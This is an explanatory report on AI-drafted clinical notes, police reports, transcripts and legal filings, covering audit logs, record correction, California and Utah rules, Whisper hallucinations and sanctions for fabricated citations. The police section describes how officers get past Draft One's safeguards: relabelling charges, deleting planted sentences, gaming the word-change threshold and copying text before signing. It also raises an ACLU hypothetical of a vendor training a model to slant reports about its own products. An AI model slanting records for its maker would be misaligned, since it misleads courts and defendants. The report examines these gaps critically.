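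Like other audit trails, the log might not show that a language model wrote the examination section in the rash note. That depends on whether the scribe labels its text when it enters the chart and whether the health record system keeps the label. A health-data format called FHIR Provenance can record software as an author, but only if the hospital uses it.

The HIPAA Security Rule, at 45 CFR 164.312, requires healthcare providers and their vendors to give each user a unique identifier and to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. The rule lets organisations decide which events to log and does not specifically require them to identify AI-written text.

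The rule also requires organisations to protect patient information from improper alteration or destruction. As adopted in 2003, it calls for an electronic check for unauthorised changes, such as a hash value, but lets organisations use an alternative if they document why. The US health department proposed tightening this requirement in January 2025. Neither version would stop a doctor from signing an invented examination into the chart, because the doctor is an authorised user.

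Separate federal rules cover certified health record software. The criteria in force in 2025, at 45 CFR 170.315(d), required the software to log users' actions, to have no way of changing or deleting those entries, and to detect tampering with the log. In December 2025 the government proposed removing more than half of all certification criteria, so a hospital should ask its supplier which protections its current system has. A scribe that runs as a separate app may not be certified.

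A hospital investigating a disputed note may therefore need two logs. Its own would show who opened and signed the note, while the scribe company's might show when the software created the draft and when it deleted the audio.

### Correcting a signed note

A clinician should correct a signed note by adding to it rather than replacing the text. Medicare's instructions to the contractors who review medical records require that corrections and late entries be clearly labeled, dated and attributed to an author, and that the original content remain identifiable. A late entry adds something the clinician left out at the time, and it should carry the date they wrote it, not the date of the visit.

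For the rash note, the doctor could add: "Correction, 3 December 2026. This was a telephone consultation. I did not examine the patient, and the physical examination section is wrong." Asking the scribe to generate a new note would be a poor fix because it could change other sentences, and the new note would still need to be labelled as a later entry.

Patients can request corrections too. Under 45 CFR 164.526, the provider normally has 60 days to respond and can extend that once by 30 days. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. According to McDermott, this right doesn't extend to drafts. If a patient disputes the note's account of the examination after the clinic has deleted the audio, they may have no evidence except their own recollection.

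The correction also needs to reach other documents. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that other clinicians may copy a signed note, summarise it in a referral or feed it to another AI tool. An incorrect dose can then appear in the next medication list. Copying was common long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes.

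An addendum to the first note doesn't correct those copies. The audit log shows who opened the note before the correction, so the clinic can warn the people most likely to have relied on it. However, the log won't list anyone who read the text only in a referral letter.

### Audit logs in malpractice cases

Most, if not all, malpractice cases now include a request for the data behind the medical record, according to *Always On*, an article from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to provide the audit trail for a patient's records because it was likely to contain information about care after surgery.

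A log can show whether a doctor opened a test result before deciding on treatment, or changed a note after learning that the patient had died. Late changes can be legitimate, since doctors do remember things afterwards, but an honest, labelled addendum is much easier to defend than an unmarked edit later found in the log.

When an AI scribe drafts a note, the time between the doctor opening it and signing it may become important. Suppose a 400-word draft includes an examination that the scribe invented, and the log shows that the doctor signed the draft 15 seconds after opening it. At 250 words a minute, reading it would have taken about 96 seconds. The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor never read the part about the examination.

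The doctor might answer that they had read the draft earlier in the scribe's own app, which the hospital's log doesn't cover. A long interval proves little either, because the doctor could have left the note open while seeing someone else.

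## Police reports and transcripts made from recordings

Police officers also sign text that software has drafted from a recording. Police departments usually keep the recording as evidence for longer than clinics keep theirs, so a lawyer who doubts a sentence in a report can often check it against the video, but an error that nobody suspects may go unchecked.

An AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because the body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post that retells local television coverage from January, contrasts this easily spotted error with a hypothetical subtler one, in which a suspect reaches toward his waistband but the report says he reached into it. The sentence would look normal, but the changed word could help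 justify a search or a shooting.

### From body camera to draft

The television coverage attributed the frog to Draft One, a product of Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and speech-recognition software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length from about 200 to 800 words.

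The software then suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or speak them. A language model combines these additions with the transcript. In Axon's own records system, the model also uses what the officer has already entered in the report form. Where a necessary fact is missing, the model leaves a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. The officer corrects the draft and submits it or copies it into another company's records system.

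Departments can also let officers generate a draft from their own account alone, with no recording. The draft may read just like one based on an hour of audio.

Draft One does not analyse the video, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A silent movement toward a waistband therefore appears in the draft only if somebody mentions it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to describe what they see while recording, repeat what people tell them, and translate aloud, because the software supports only English.

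This advice should produce fuller drafts, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the source material. If an officer mistakenly shouts "he's reaching into his waistband", the transcript will be accurate, but a draft that repeats the claim as fact will be wrong. Only the video could show whether the officer was right. Yet by default, people assigned a newly created role in Axon's system can read transcripts and use Draft One but can't watch the footage. A department should change that setting before asking anyone to vouch for a draft.

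### What Axon keeps

When EFF investigated Draft One in July 2025, the software did not store the AI draft. If an officer copied the text into another company's system and closed the browser tab, the draft disappeared. An Axon product manager had told police customers that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that the comparison fails because a Draft One report has two authors. EFF has the better argument, because an officer can't explain under oath why a language model produced a particular word.

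Axon has since changed the product. Its guide describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that lets US departments keep the original AI draft. The feature is off by default, which Axon explains as a way to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its retention rules. Even with it on, a good deal is missing:

| Material | Does Axon's system keep it? |
|---|---|
| Body-camera recording | Yes, for the period the department sets |
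| Details the officer typed or spoke before drafting | No, but the log shows that the officer gave some |
| Original AI draft | Only if the department has switched retention on |
| Edited versions between the draft and the final text | No |
| Final report | Yes, unless the department uses another company's records system |

Suppose the final report says the suspect reached into his waistband. If the saved draft says "toward", somebody changed the word after the AI wrote the draft. If the draft already says "into", the word could have come from the audio, the officer's additions or the model. An investigator can rule out the audio by listening to it. If the log also shows that the officer added no details, and the report form contains nothing similar, the model probably invented the word. But if the officer added details, nobody can find out what they were. Axon encourages officers to think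 of these additions as "an informal memo for your eyes only", although they can end up in a criminal case.

The guide also leaves some doubt about which draft counts as the original. Officers can ask for a shorter or longer version, or discard a draft and try again. Axon defines the original as the version the officer reviewed before inserting it into the report, so an earlier draft with different wording may be lost.

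### What the logs show

Axon's logs record who requested a draft, the internet address the request came from, the recordings used and the officer's answers about the incident. By default, Draft One does not write about felonies or arrests, although departments can lift these restrictions. If an officer gets around the block by relabelling a felony as a misdemeanour, the logged answer is evidence of it.

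The logs also record the full text of the required statement and when an officer signed it. Newer entries record downloads and deletions of saved drafts and changes to the retention settings. None of these entries shows which words the officer changed.

In 2025, some departments struggled to find their AI-assisted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every user in a department, which should make AI-assisted reports much easier to find.

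An audit trail will not find text that officers move outside the normal process. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that some police chiefs did not know which reports AI had drafted, because officers had pasted the text into reports they presented as their own. He adds that departments in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately switched off the software's default disclosures.

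### Squirrels, word counts and signatures

Draft One has three optional or adjustable safeguards meant to make officers read what they sign.

A department can have the software plant absurd sentences in each draft. One of Axon's examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer cannot submit or copy the report until they remove the planted sentences. This catches officers who don't read the draft at all, but an officer can find and delete the absurd sentences without checking the rest against what happened. According to EFF, Axon also told a Colorado department about a software bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

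A department can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. If a report falls short, the department can block it or just show a warning.

Moved and deleted words count as changes, so an officer could probably meet the 10% threshold by moving a 40-word paragraph from the top of the report to the bottom, without checking any facts. New text in the placeholders also counts, so an officer who fills in 40 words about the weather, the lighting and the colour of the car can leave everything the AI wrote unchanged. Removing the planted squirrels doesn't count.

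The threshold can also hinder a careful officer. If the only error in the 400-word draft is "into" instead of "toward", correcting it changes 0.25% of the words. The software will then require 39 more changes to sentences that were already right, and each could introduce a mistake. Requiring officers to confirm each important claim against the recording would take longer but would be a more useful test.

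Finally, the officer must type their name under a statement. In the default version, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, confirms that they reviewed the report in detail and believe it accurately represents their recollection, and agrees to testify to its accuracy if necessary. Like a doctor's signature on a scribe's note, the typed name makes the officer responsible for the report but doesn't show how carefully they read it.

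This step also has a gap, because officers can copy up to half the draft, in passages of up to 250 characters each, before the software asks for a signature. The log would still show that the officer had requested a draft.

### California's law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code. The enacted text (State of California, *California SB 524*) requires police agencies to have a policy under which each AI-assisted report names the AI program and prominently states: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can appear on every page or once in the body of the report, though many summaries describe it only as a notice on every page.

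The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft, defined as the one produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video and audio they used.

The law does not require the audit trail to identify who changed the report, though the bill originally did. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB524* (2025) compares the February and March 2025 versions, which required the software to record anyone who made changes and retain all changes to the AI's text. Agencies also had to keep every draft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) shows that by 25 June the bill required agencies to keep only the first draft and no longer required editors to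 be identified.

LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's summary, still lists "who made edits or changes" among the requirements, although the law omits it. A department that relied on the summary would do more than the law demands, which is harmless, but a defence lawyer might ask for a log that the department never had to create.

In the waistband example, California's rules would preserve the first wording, the final wording and the recording. If a sergeant changed "toward" to "into" while reviewing the report, it would still carry the officer's signature, and the law would not require a record that the sergeant made the change.

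The law also specifies that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. That seems fair to an officer who rejected a false sentence before signing. The rule could make it harder for a defence lawyer to present the draft as the officer's earlier, conflicting account, although the lawyer could still ask why the officer changed it.

The law's definition of AI also limits its reach. The law covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or rework an officer's dictated report. An officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report may not be covered.

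### Compliance so far

A California department that uses Draft One has to turn on draft retention, which Axon leaves off by default. It also needs to be careful with a setting that deletes each draft along with its recording, because it may have to keep the report longer than the video. Axon advises departments to leave this setting off in that case.

Axon's default footer repeats the officer's acknowledgement, and neither includes the sentence California requires. In the acknowledgement, officers state that they believe the report matches their recollection, which isn't quite the same as verifying that its facts are true. Departments can write their own text for both the footer and the acknowledgement. Officers can delete the footer from a report, so a supervisor should check that it is still there.

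Police departments' first responses to the law varied with how they were using AI. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reported that police in Fresno were already using Draft One when the governor signed the bill. San Diego's department did not allow AI-written reports, but the law requires a policy anyway, so the department issued one on 31 December, the day before the deadline. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) states that the order doesn't authorise officers to use any AI program.

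It is much easier to verify that a department has a policy than that it follows one. California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF points out, so journalists can't request a batch and check for the notices. Defence lawyers see the reports in their own cases, and they may be the first to discover that a department has not kept its drafts. The law sets no penalty and doesn't specify how judges should treat a report that breaks the rules.

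### Utah and the other states

Utah acted first. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read and reviewed the report for accuracy. It is weaker than California's law on evidence but covers more kinds of record and software:

| Requirement | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
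| Notice that AI helped write the report | Yes, naming each program | Yes |
| Author confirms having reviewed it | Yes, and verifies the facts | Yes |
| Agency keeps the first AI draft | Yes | No |
| Audit trail of AI use | Yes | No |
| Record of who changed the text | No | No |
| Covers general chatbots | Possibly not | Yes |
| Covers other police records | Only official reports | Yes |

Under Utah's law, a reader of the frog report would learn that AI had helped to write it. But if the officer had corrected the draft before signing, the law wouldn't require anyone to keep evidence that the draft had mentioned a frog.

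In 2026, the Utah Senate voted 28–0 for a bill that would have required police agencies to publish their AI policies online, but it did not become law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, from mid-2026, counted "at least two" states with laws on AI-written police reports, California and Utah. Texas and Colorado have broader AI laws that also affect the police. Texas's law focuses on transparency and banned uses, and Colorado's on discrimination, according to CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026).

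### The case for AI reports

The main argument for these tools is that they save time. Police departments are short of staff, and officers complain that paperwork keeps them at their desks. Axon claims that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

Independent evidence is less encouraging. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that the only randomised trial of the claim had found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Newer versions may be faster, and some departments report time savings, but a department that measures only speed will reward officers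 who skip checking the drafts.

Supporters also argue that a draft based on a recording could be more complete than one based on an officer's memory at the end of a shift. This is plausible for what people said aloud. An Oklahoma City detective, Jason Lucas, claimed that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard". The committee rejected this because a language model can add inferences. The committee cited a doctor's testimony about an AI scribe that had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

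Vendors other than Axon offer similar tools. Mark43, which sells software to more than 300 public safety agencies, told Stateline that its system logs AI-assisted activity and that officers remain responsible for verifying the text. Its lead AI product manager, Zach Barden, argued that AI should increase accountability. AI could do so if the system kept the prompts, the drafts and each edit, since a traditional report doesn't show how an officer arrived at the wording.

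Police groups, including a police chiefs' association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California, nevertheless opposed SB 524. The state's public defenders' association sponsored the bill, and Senator Jesse Arreguín wrote it. In *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from his office, Arreguín credited AI with reducing the time police spend on reports but warned that a false statement in one could deprive someone of their freedom.

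### Prosecutors and other critics

Some prosecutors are wary because they have to rely on the reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept police narratives written with AI, though its memo, quoted by EFF, left open accepting them once the products improve. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

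Few cases reach a trial that might expose a mistake. Ferguson notes that more than 95% of US criminal cases end in plea bargains, and that in minor cases the police report may determine the charge, whether the defendant stays in jail and what deal the prosecutor offers. A defendant who pleads guilty to get home sooner may never have a lawyer compare the report with the video.

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union points out a conflict of interest. Companies that sell report-writing software may also sell other equipment that appears in the reports. Axon, for example, makes Tasers. A vendor could train its model to leave its products out of a report or describe them favourably. Stanley's argument is about vendors' incentives. An outsider could learn little from a single report about whether any vendor had acted on them,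 but might learn more by comparing thousands of saved drafts with the recordings.

Better data could settle the disagreement over time savings and accuracy. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a Justice Department programme to evaluate these tools, because most of the country's more than 18,000 police agencies lack the expertise to do so.

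### When speech recognition invents words

Errors in a police report can also start in the transcript it is based on. AI transcripts of court hearings, police interviews and council meetings can contain errors too.

The errors in older speech-recognition systems were mostly wrong or missing words. Some newer systems work more like a language model, predicting each piece of text from both the audio and the text they have already produced. This helps with mumbled speech, because the context suggests what the speaker probably meant. But if the audio contains only a long pause or background noise, the system may still produce a likely continuation, which puts a sentence in the transcript that nobody spoke.

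In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's Whisper invents text when it transcribes speech. They used it to transcribe 13,140 short audio clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as references to violence. Whisper was more likely to invent text in clips with longer silences.

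A rate of 1% per clip adds up quickly, as errors per sentence do in clinical notes. If an hour-long interview consists of 360 ten-second clips and errors are independent, the chance that at least one clip contains invented text is about 97% (1 − 0.99^360). The study used 2023 versions of Whisper, so this is not an estimate for the software courts or police can buy in late 2026.

The usual measure of accuracy, the word error rate, can hide this kind of problem:

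word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a suspect says "I did not hit him" and the transcript reads "I did hit him". In a 10,000-word interview, that deletion produces an error rate of 0.01%, the same as a missing "um". The error rate also doesn't normally count words attributed to the wrong speaker. If a detective says "you were there" and the transcript attributes the line to the suspect, the record contains a false admission even though every word is correct.

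Anyone choosing a transcription system for interviews should test it on their own recordings and count invented sentences, lost negations and mislabelled speakers separately. The recordings should include long silences, people talking over each other, and the accents expected in real interviews.

### Who certifies a transcript

A named person vouches for the whole text of a court transcript, a safeguard that most AI transcripts lack. In US federal courts, a transcript certified by the court reporter, or by another person the court designates, counts as a correct statement of the proceedings unless someone shows otherwise (28 U.S.C. § 753). A party who spots an error can ask the trial court to correct the record for an appeal.

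The officer in charge of a deposition, which is sworn testimony given before trial, must certify that the transcript accurately records what the witness said. If the witness or a party asks in time, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(e) gives the witness 30 days to review the transcript and list any changes, with reasons. The officer attaches that list to the transcript, so a reader can see both the original answer and the correction. California does not require police reports to show both.

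A reporter can draft a transcript with speech recognition and still certify it honestly, provided they check it against the recording or their own notes. The certificate doesn't prove that they checked. But a certified transcript, unlike one straight from an app, gives the parties someone to question, usually a person who was in the room or has listened to the audio.

### Recording or transcript?

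Whether the recording or the transcript prevails in a dispute depends on the setting. In a federal court hearing, the certified transcript is the official record. For a recorded police interview, the recording normally prevails. Under the model jury instructions of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, an English-language recording is the evidence and the transcript is only a guide, so jurors who hear something different from the transcript should go by what they hear. For a recording in another language, jurors generally have to rely on the translation the court has admitted, even if they speak the language.

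If the transcript omits a suspect's "not", the rule protects the suspect as long as someone plays that part of the interview. Jurors who read the transcript while they listen may also hear what they expect from it. A defence lawyer should listen to the disputed passage before reading it.

In local government, the official record of a meeting may be the signed minutes rather than a recording or transcript. Under the Local Government Act 1972, English councils draw up minutes, and the person chairing the same meeting or the next suitable one signs them. Courts then accept the signed minutes as evidence without further proof. If AI drafts minutes in which a committee "upheld" an objection that it only "noted", councillors have one obvious opportunity to catch the mistake, when the minutes are presented for signing. If the council has already deleted the audio, they have to check the wording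 from memory.

When software drafts a social worker's note of a home visit, the social worker is probably the only person who will read it before colleagues begin to rely on it. If the software attributes a parent's words to a child, the social worker may be the only one in a position to catch the error early. The family may not see the note until months later, in a court file. The social worker should check any statement that could affect a decision about the child against the audio, and quote the exact words in the note with their time in the recording.

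## Fabricated citations in court filings and rulings

A legal brief should be easier to check than a clinical note or a police report, because the cases it cites are usually in public law reports. Fabricated citations, which refer to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist, are therefore among the simplest AI errors to prove. Lawyers and people representing themselves still file them, and a few have appeared in judges' rulings.

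### How a false authority gets into a brief

Because a language model predicts likely text, it can produce a citation with two plausible names, a volume number and a page number, whether or not the case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first US case involving fabricated AI citations to attract wide attention, lawyers relied on a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* that ChatGPT had made up. The volume and page number in its citation belonged to a different case, as Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a sanctions order from the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court.

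An invented quotation from a real case is harder to spot than an invented case, and Elrod writes that the problem now often takes this form. The court found 16 fabricated quotations in the *Fletcher* brief, along with five other serious misstatements. One of the five was a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had upheld one. Checking only that the earlier case existed would not have revealed the error.

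Lawyers can get fake cases from AI answers in internet searches as well as from chatbots. In autumn 2026, an English prosecutor cited a fake case that apparently came from such an answer, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

A false authority can also enter a brief after the research is finished. If a lawyer asks an AI tool to improve the style of a correct draft, the tool may regenerate the whole text, including quotations that must match their sources word for word. Even a change in punctuation can create a false quotation, for example if the software puts quotation marks around a paraphrase of a judge.

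### The brief that ChatGPT "enhanced"

The clearest case of AI editing is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal over employment claims. The plaintiff's lawyer told the court that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and used other AI platforms to check the result for errors. He admitted that he had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a summary of 19 US disciplinary matters by the legal data company Vaquill AI.

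In one lawyer's opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fake, and his reply brief contained more. According to the opinion quoted by SoCal Appellate (2025), many of the cited cases did not discuss the topics he cited them for, and a few did not exist. On 12 September 2025 the court fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and told its clerk to notify the State Bar.

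The opposing lawyers had apparently missed the fakes too. The court agreed with them that the appeal was frivolous but refused to award them their fees, noting that they had never reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court's own order (WisBlawg, 2025).

If the lawyer's account is right, comparing his own draft with the enhanced version would have shown every quotation ChatGPT had added or altered. He checked the enhanced version with other AI tools instead, and they missed at least 21 fabricated quotations.

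In another case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the original decisions or misrepresented them, AFP reports. The lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course.

Other claims that an editing tool was to blame are less convincing. All nine citations in a brief for a Washington, DC, fraud case were faulty. Glenn Ellis, the lawyer who wrote it, first said he suspected that the writing assistants Grammarly and ProWritingAid had inserted the errors, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded a different explanation in its order in *Smith v. Athena Construction Group* (2025). Ellis had used an AI research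 tool to find cases and pasted its descriptions of them into the brief. He believed that either he had mistakenly added quotation marks to the descriptions or the tool had wrongly presented them as quotations.

In *Fletcher*, the lawyer claimed to have used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and found that AI had written much, if not all, of the brief. Claiming to have used AI only for editing is an appealing excuse because it makes a lawyer look less careless. The draft from before the edit, or a saved prompt, would help a court test that claim.

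### Penalties since *Mata*

The lawyers in *Mata* made their position much worse by standing by the cases after the other side questioned them. They submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. The $5,000 penalty was widely publicized, but it did not stop other lawyers from citing fabricated cases.

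By July 2025, the federal judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* had concluded that reprimands and modest fines were not working. Lawyers from what Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* calls a prestigious Southern firm had filed five citations that came from ChatGPT. The judge removed three of them from the case. Since then, several courts have gone beyond fines:

| Case | Date of order | Main penalties |
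|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000; letters to the client and to the judges named as authors of fake opinions |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | July 2025 | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar; no fine |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | March 2026 | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees on appeal and double costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 in total for two lawyers; their client's claims dismissed for good |
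| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 and a six-month suspension from the court for each of two lawyers |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | June 2026 | Two lawyers barred from the district for two years and fined $2,500 and $3,500; two local lawyers disqualified and fined $1,000 each |

The *Couvrette* total, from a federal court in Oregon, is the largest in the US so far, but most of it is the other side's legal fees. The penalty itself was $15,500, which the court calculated at $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight real authorities with invented quotations.

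In *Whiting*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. When the court asked the two lawyers whether they had used AI, they refused to answer and called its order void. The court never established that they had used AI, though *Whiting* is often described as an AI case.

In *Withers*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases in their filings. One lawyer had used generative AI for drafting, and another had used an AI tool for research. An adversarial system relies on each side to check the other's work, but this safeguard is weak when both sides use the same kind of software without checking its output.

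These are the best-known orders, so they make the usual penalty look larger than it is. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in the main public database of such cases, and the median of those 158 was $3,000.

### What makes a penalty heavier or lighter

Courts have punished fabricated citations under existing law. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings, and appeals courts have their own rules for disciplining lawyers. In *Athena*, the judge used a statute that makes lawyers pay for proceedings they multiply "unreasonably and vexatiously". To do so, he had to find that Ellis had been at least reckless.

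In *In re Nwaubani* (2026), a lawyer denied using AI to write briefs that cited three nonexistent cases. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit publicly admonished him without deciding whether he had used it, because citing nonexistent cases breaks professional conduct rules either way.

After fabricated citations are discovered, honesty seems to matter more than anything else the lawyer can still control. In *Lnu*, one of the lawyers told the court three times that AI had not been used, then conceded that it was possible. The court tied the suspensions to this lack of candour. In *Fletcher*, the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility. By contrast, an Oregon firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations and took remedial steps satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of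 Horribles* (2026).

Candour doesn't guarantee leniency. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* admitted using ChatGPT as soon as the court ordered them to explain, but the judge still removed them from the case. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit gave a court-appointed lawyer credit for responding promptly but denied him payment for the appeal.

An incomplete correction can also make matters worse. The lawyers in *Couvrette* deleted the fake cases from their briefs but left the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a "coverup". Repeatedly filing false citations is even worse, because clients can lose a lawsuit over citations they never saw. National Law Review reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case after a lawyer kept filing false citations.

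Lawyers who sign a brief they did not write are also responsible for it. A Kansas judge held that everyone who signed a brief had a "nondelegable duty" to check its authorities, though only one of them had used ChatGPT (Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*). In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

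In *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), a court refused to sanction a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case because he had relied on Bloomberg Law, a reputable legal research service, and had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

### What the main database counts

Most published figures on this problem come from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who started a public list of cases in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

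The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. By 23 November it listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many of the entries record only a warning or an order to explain, rather than a sanction. In October, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers were marked as including a professional sanction.

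The database also cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or what share of those contain fabrications. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain a fake citation. The next year they file 300,000, and 0.5% do. The error rate has halved, but the number of faulty briefs has risen from 1,000 to 1,500. The database's count would also rise if judges checked citations more carefully.

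Cases have recently declined. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, and he doesn't consider the total very large.

Some of this decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, and if they cover the whole database, 944 of those cases date from before 2026. Yet the database had only about 712 entries at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). That suggests Charlotin has since added more than 200 older decisions, and he will probably add to the recent quarters too. The decline may still be real, but it is too early to say how large it is.

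The database also contains little information about how the fabricated citations got into the documents. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 don't identify the AI tool. It also has no separate field for whether the tool did research, wrote the draft or polished it, so nobody can use the list to count cases like *Noland*.

Other trackers may be less reliable about whether AI was involved. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the part containing them. The court referred her for possible discipline without deciding where the cases had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as the system involved.

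### Who gets caught

Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in October (59%). A person who can't afford a lawyer may have no access to a paid legal database and no training in checking citations.

The best analysis of the lawyers involved is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2025). It covers 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, from June 2023 to October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some briefs passed through more than one. Half of these were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%.

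Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm had the same error rate. Their share of the list therefore doesn't show that they are more careless. Large firms may also have staff who catch fake citations before filing, though they don't catch them all. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a court in 2026 for AI errors in a filing.

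A tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Grammarly and ProWritingAid appear once each, and both entries probably come from Ellis's first explanation in *Athena*.

### The English approach

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against the council. In the second case, a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI.

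The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It judged that the barrister's conduct could justify contempt proceedings but decided against starting them, partly because of her inexperience. It also warned that the most serious cases could lead to a police investigation. The judges concluded that more guidance alone would not be enough and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

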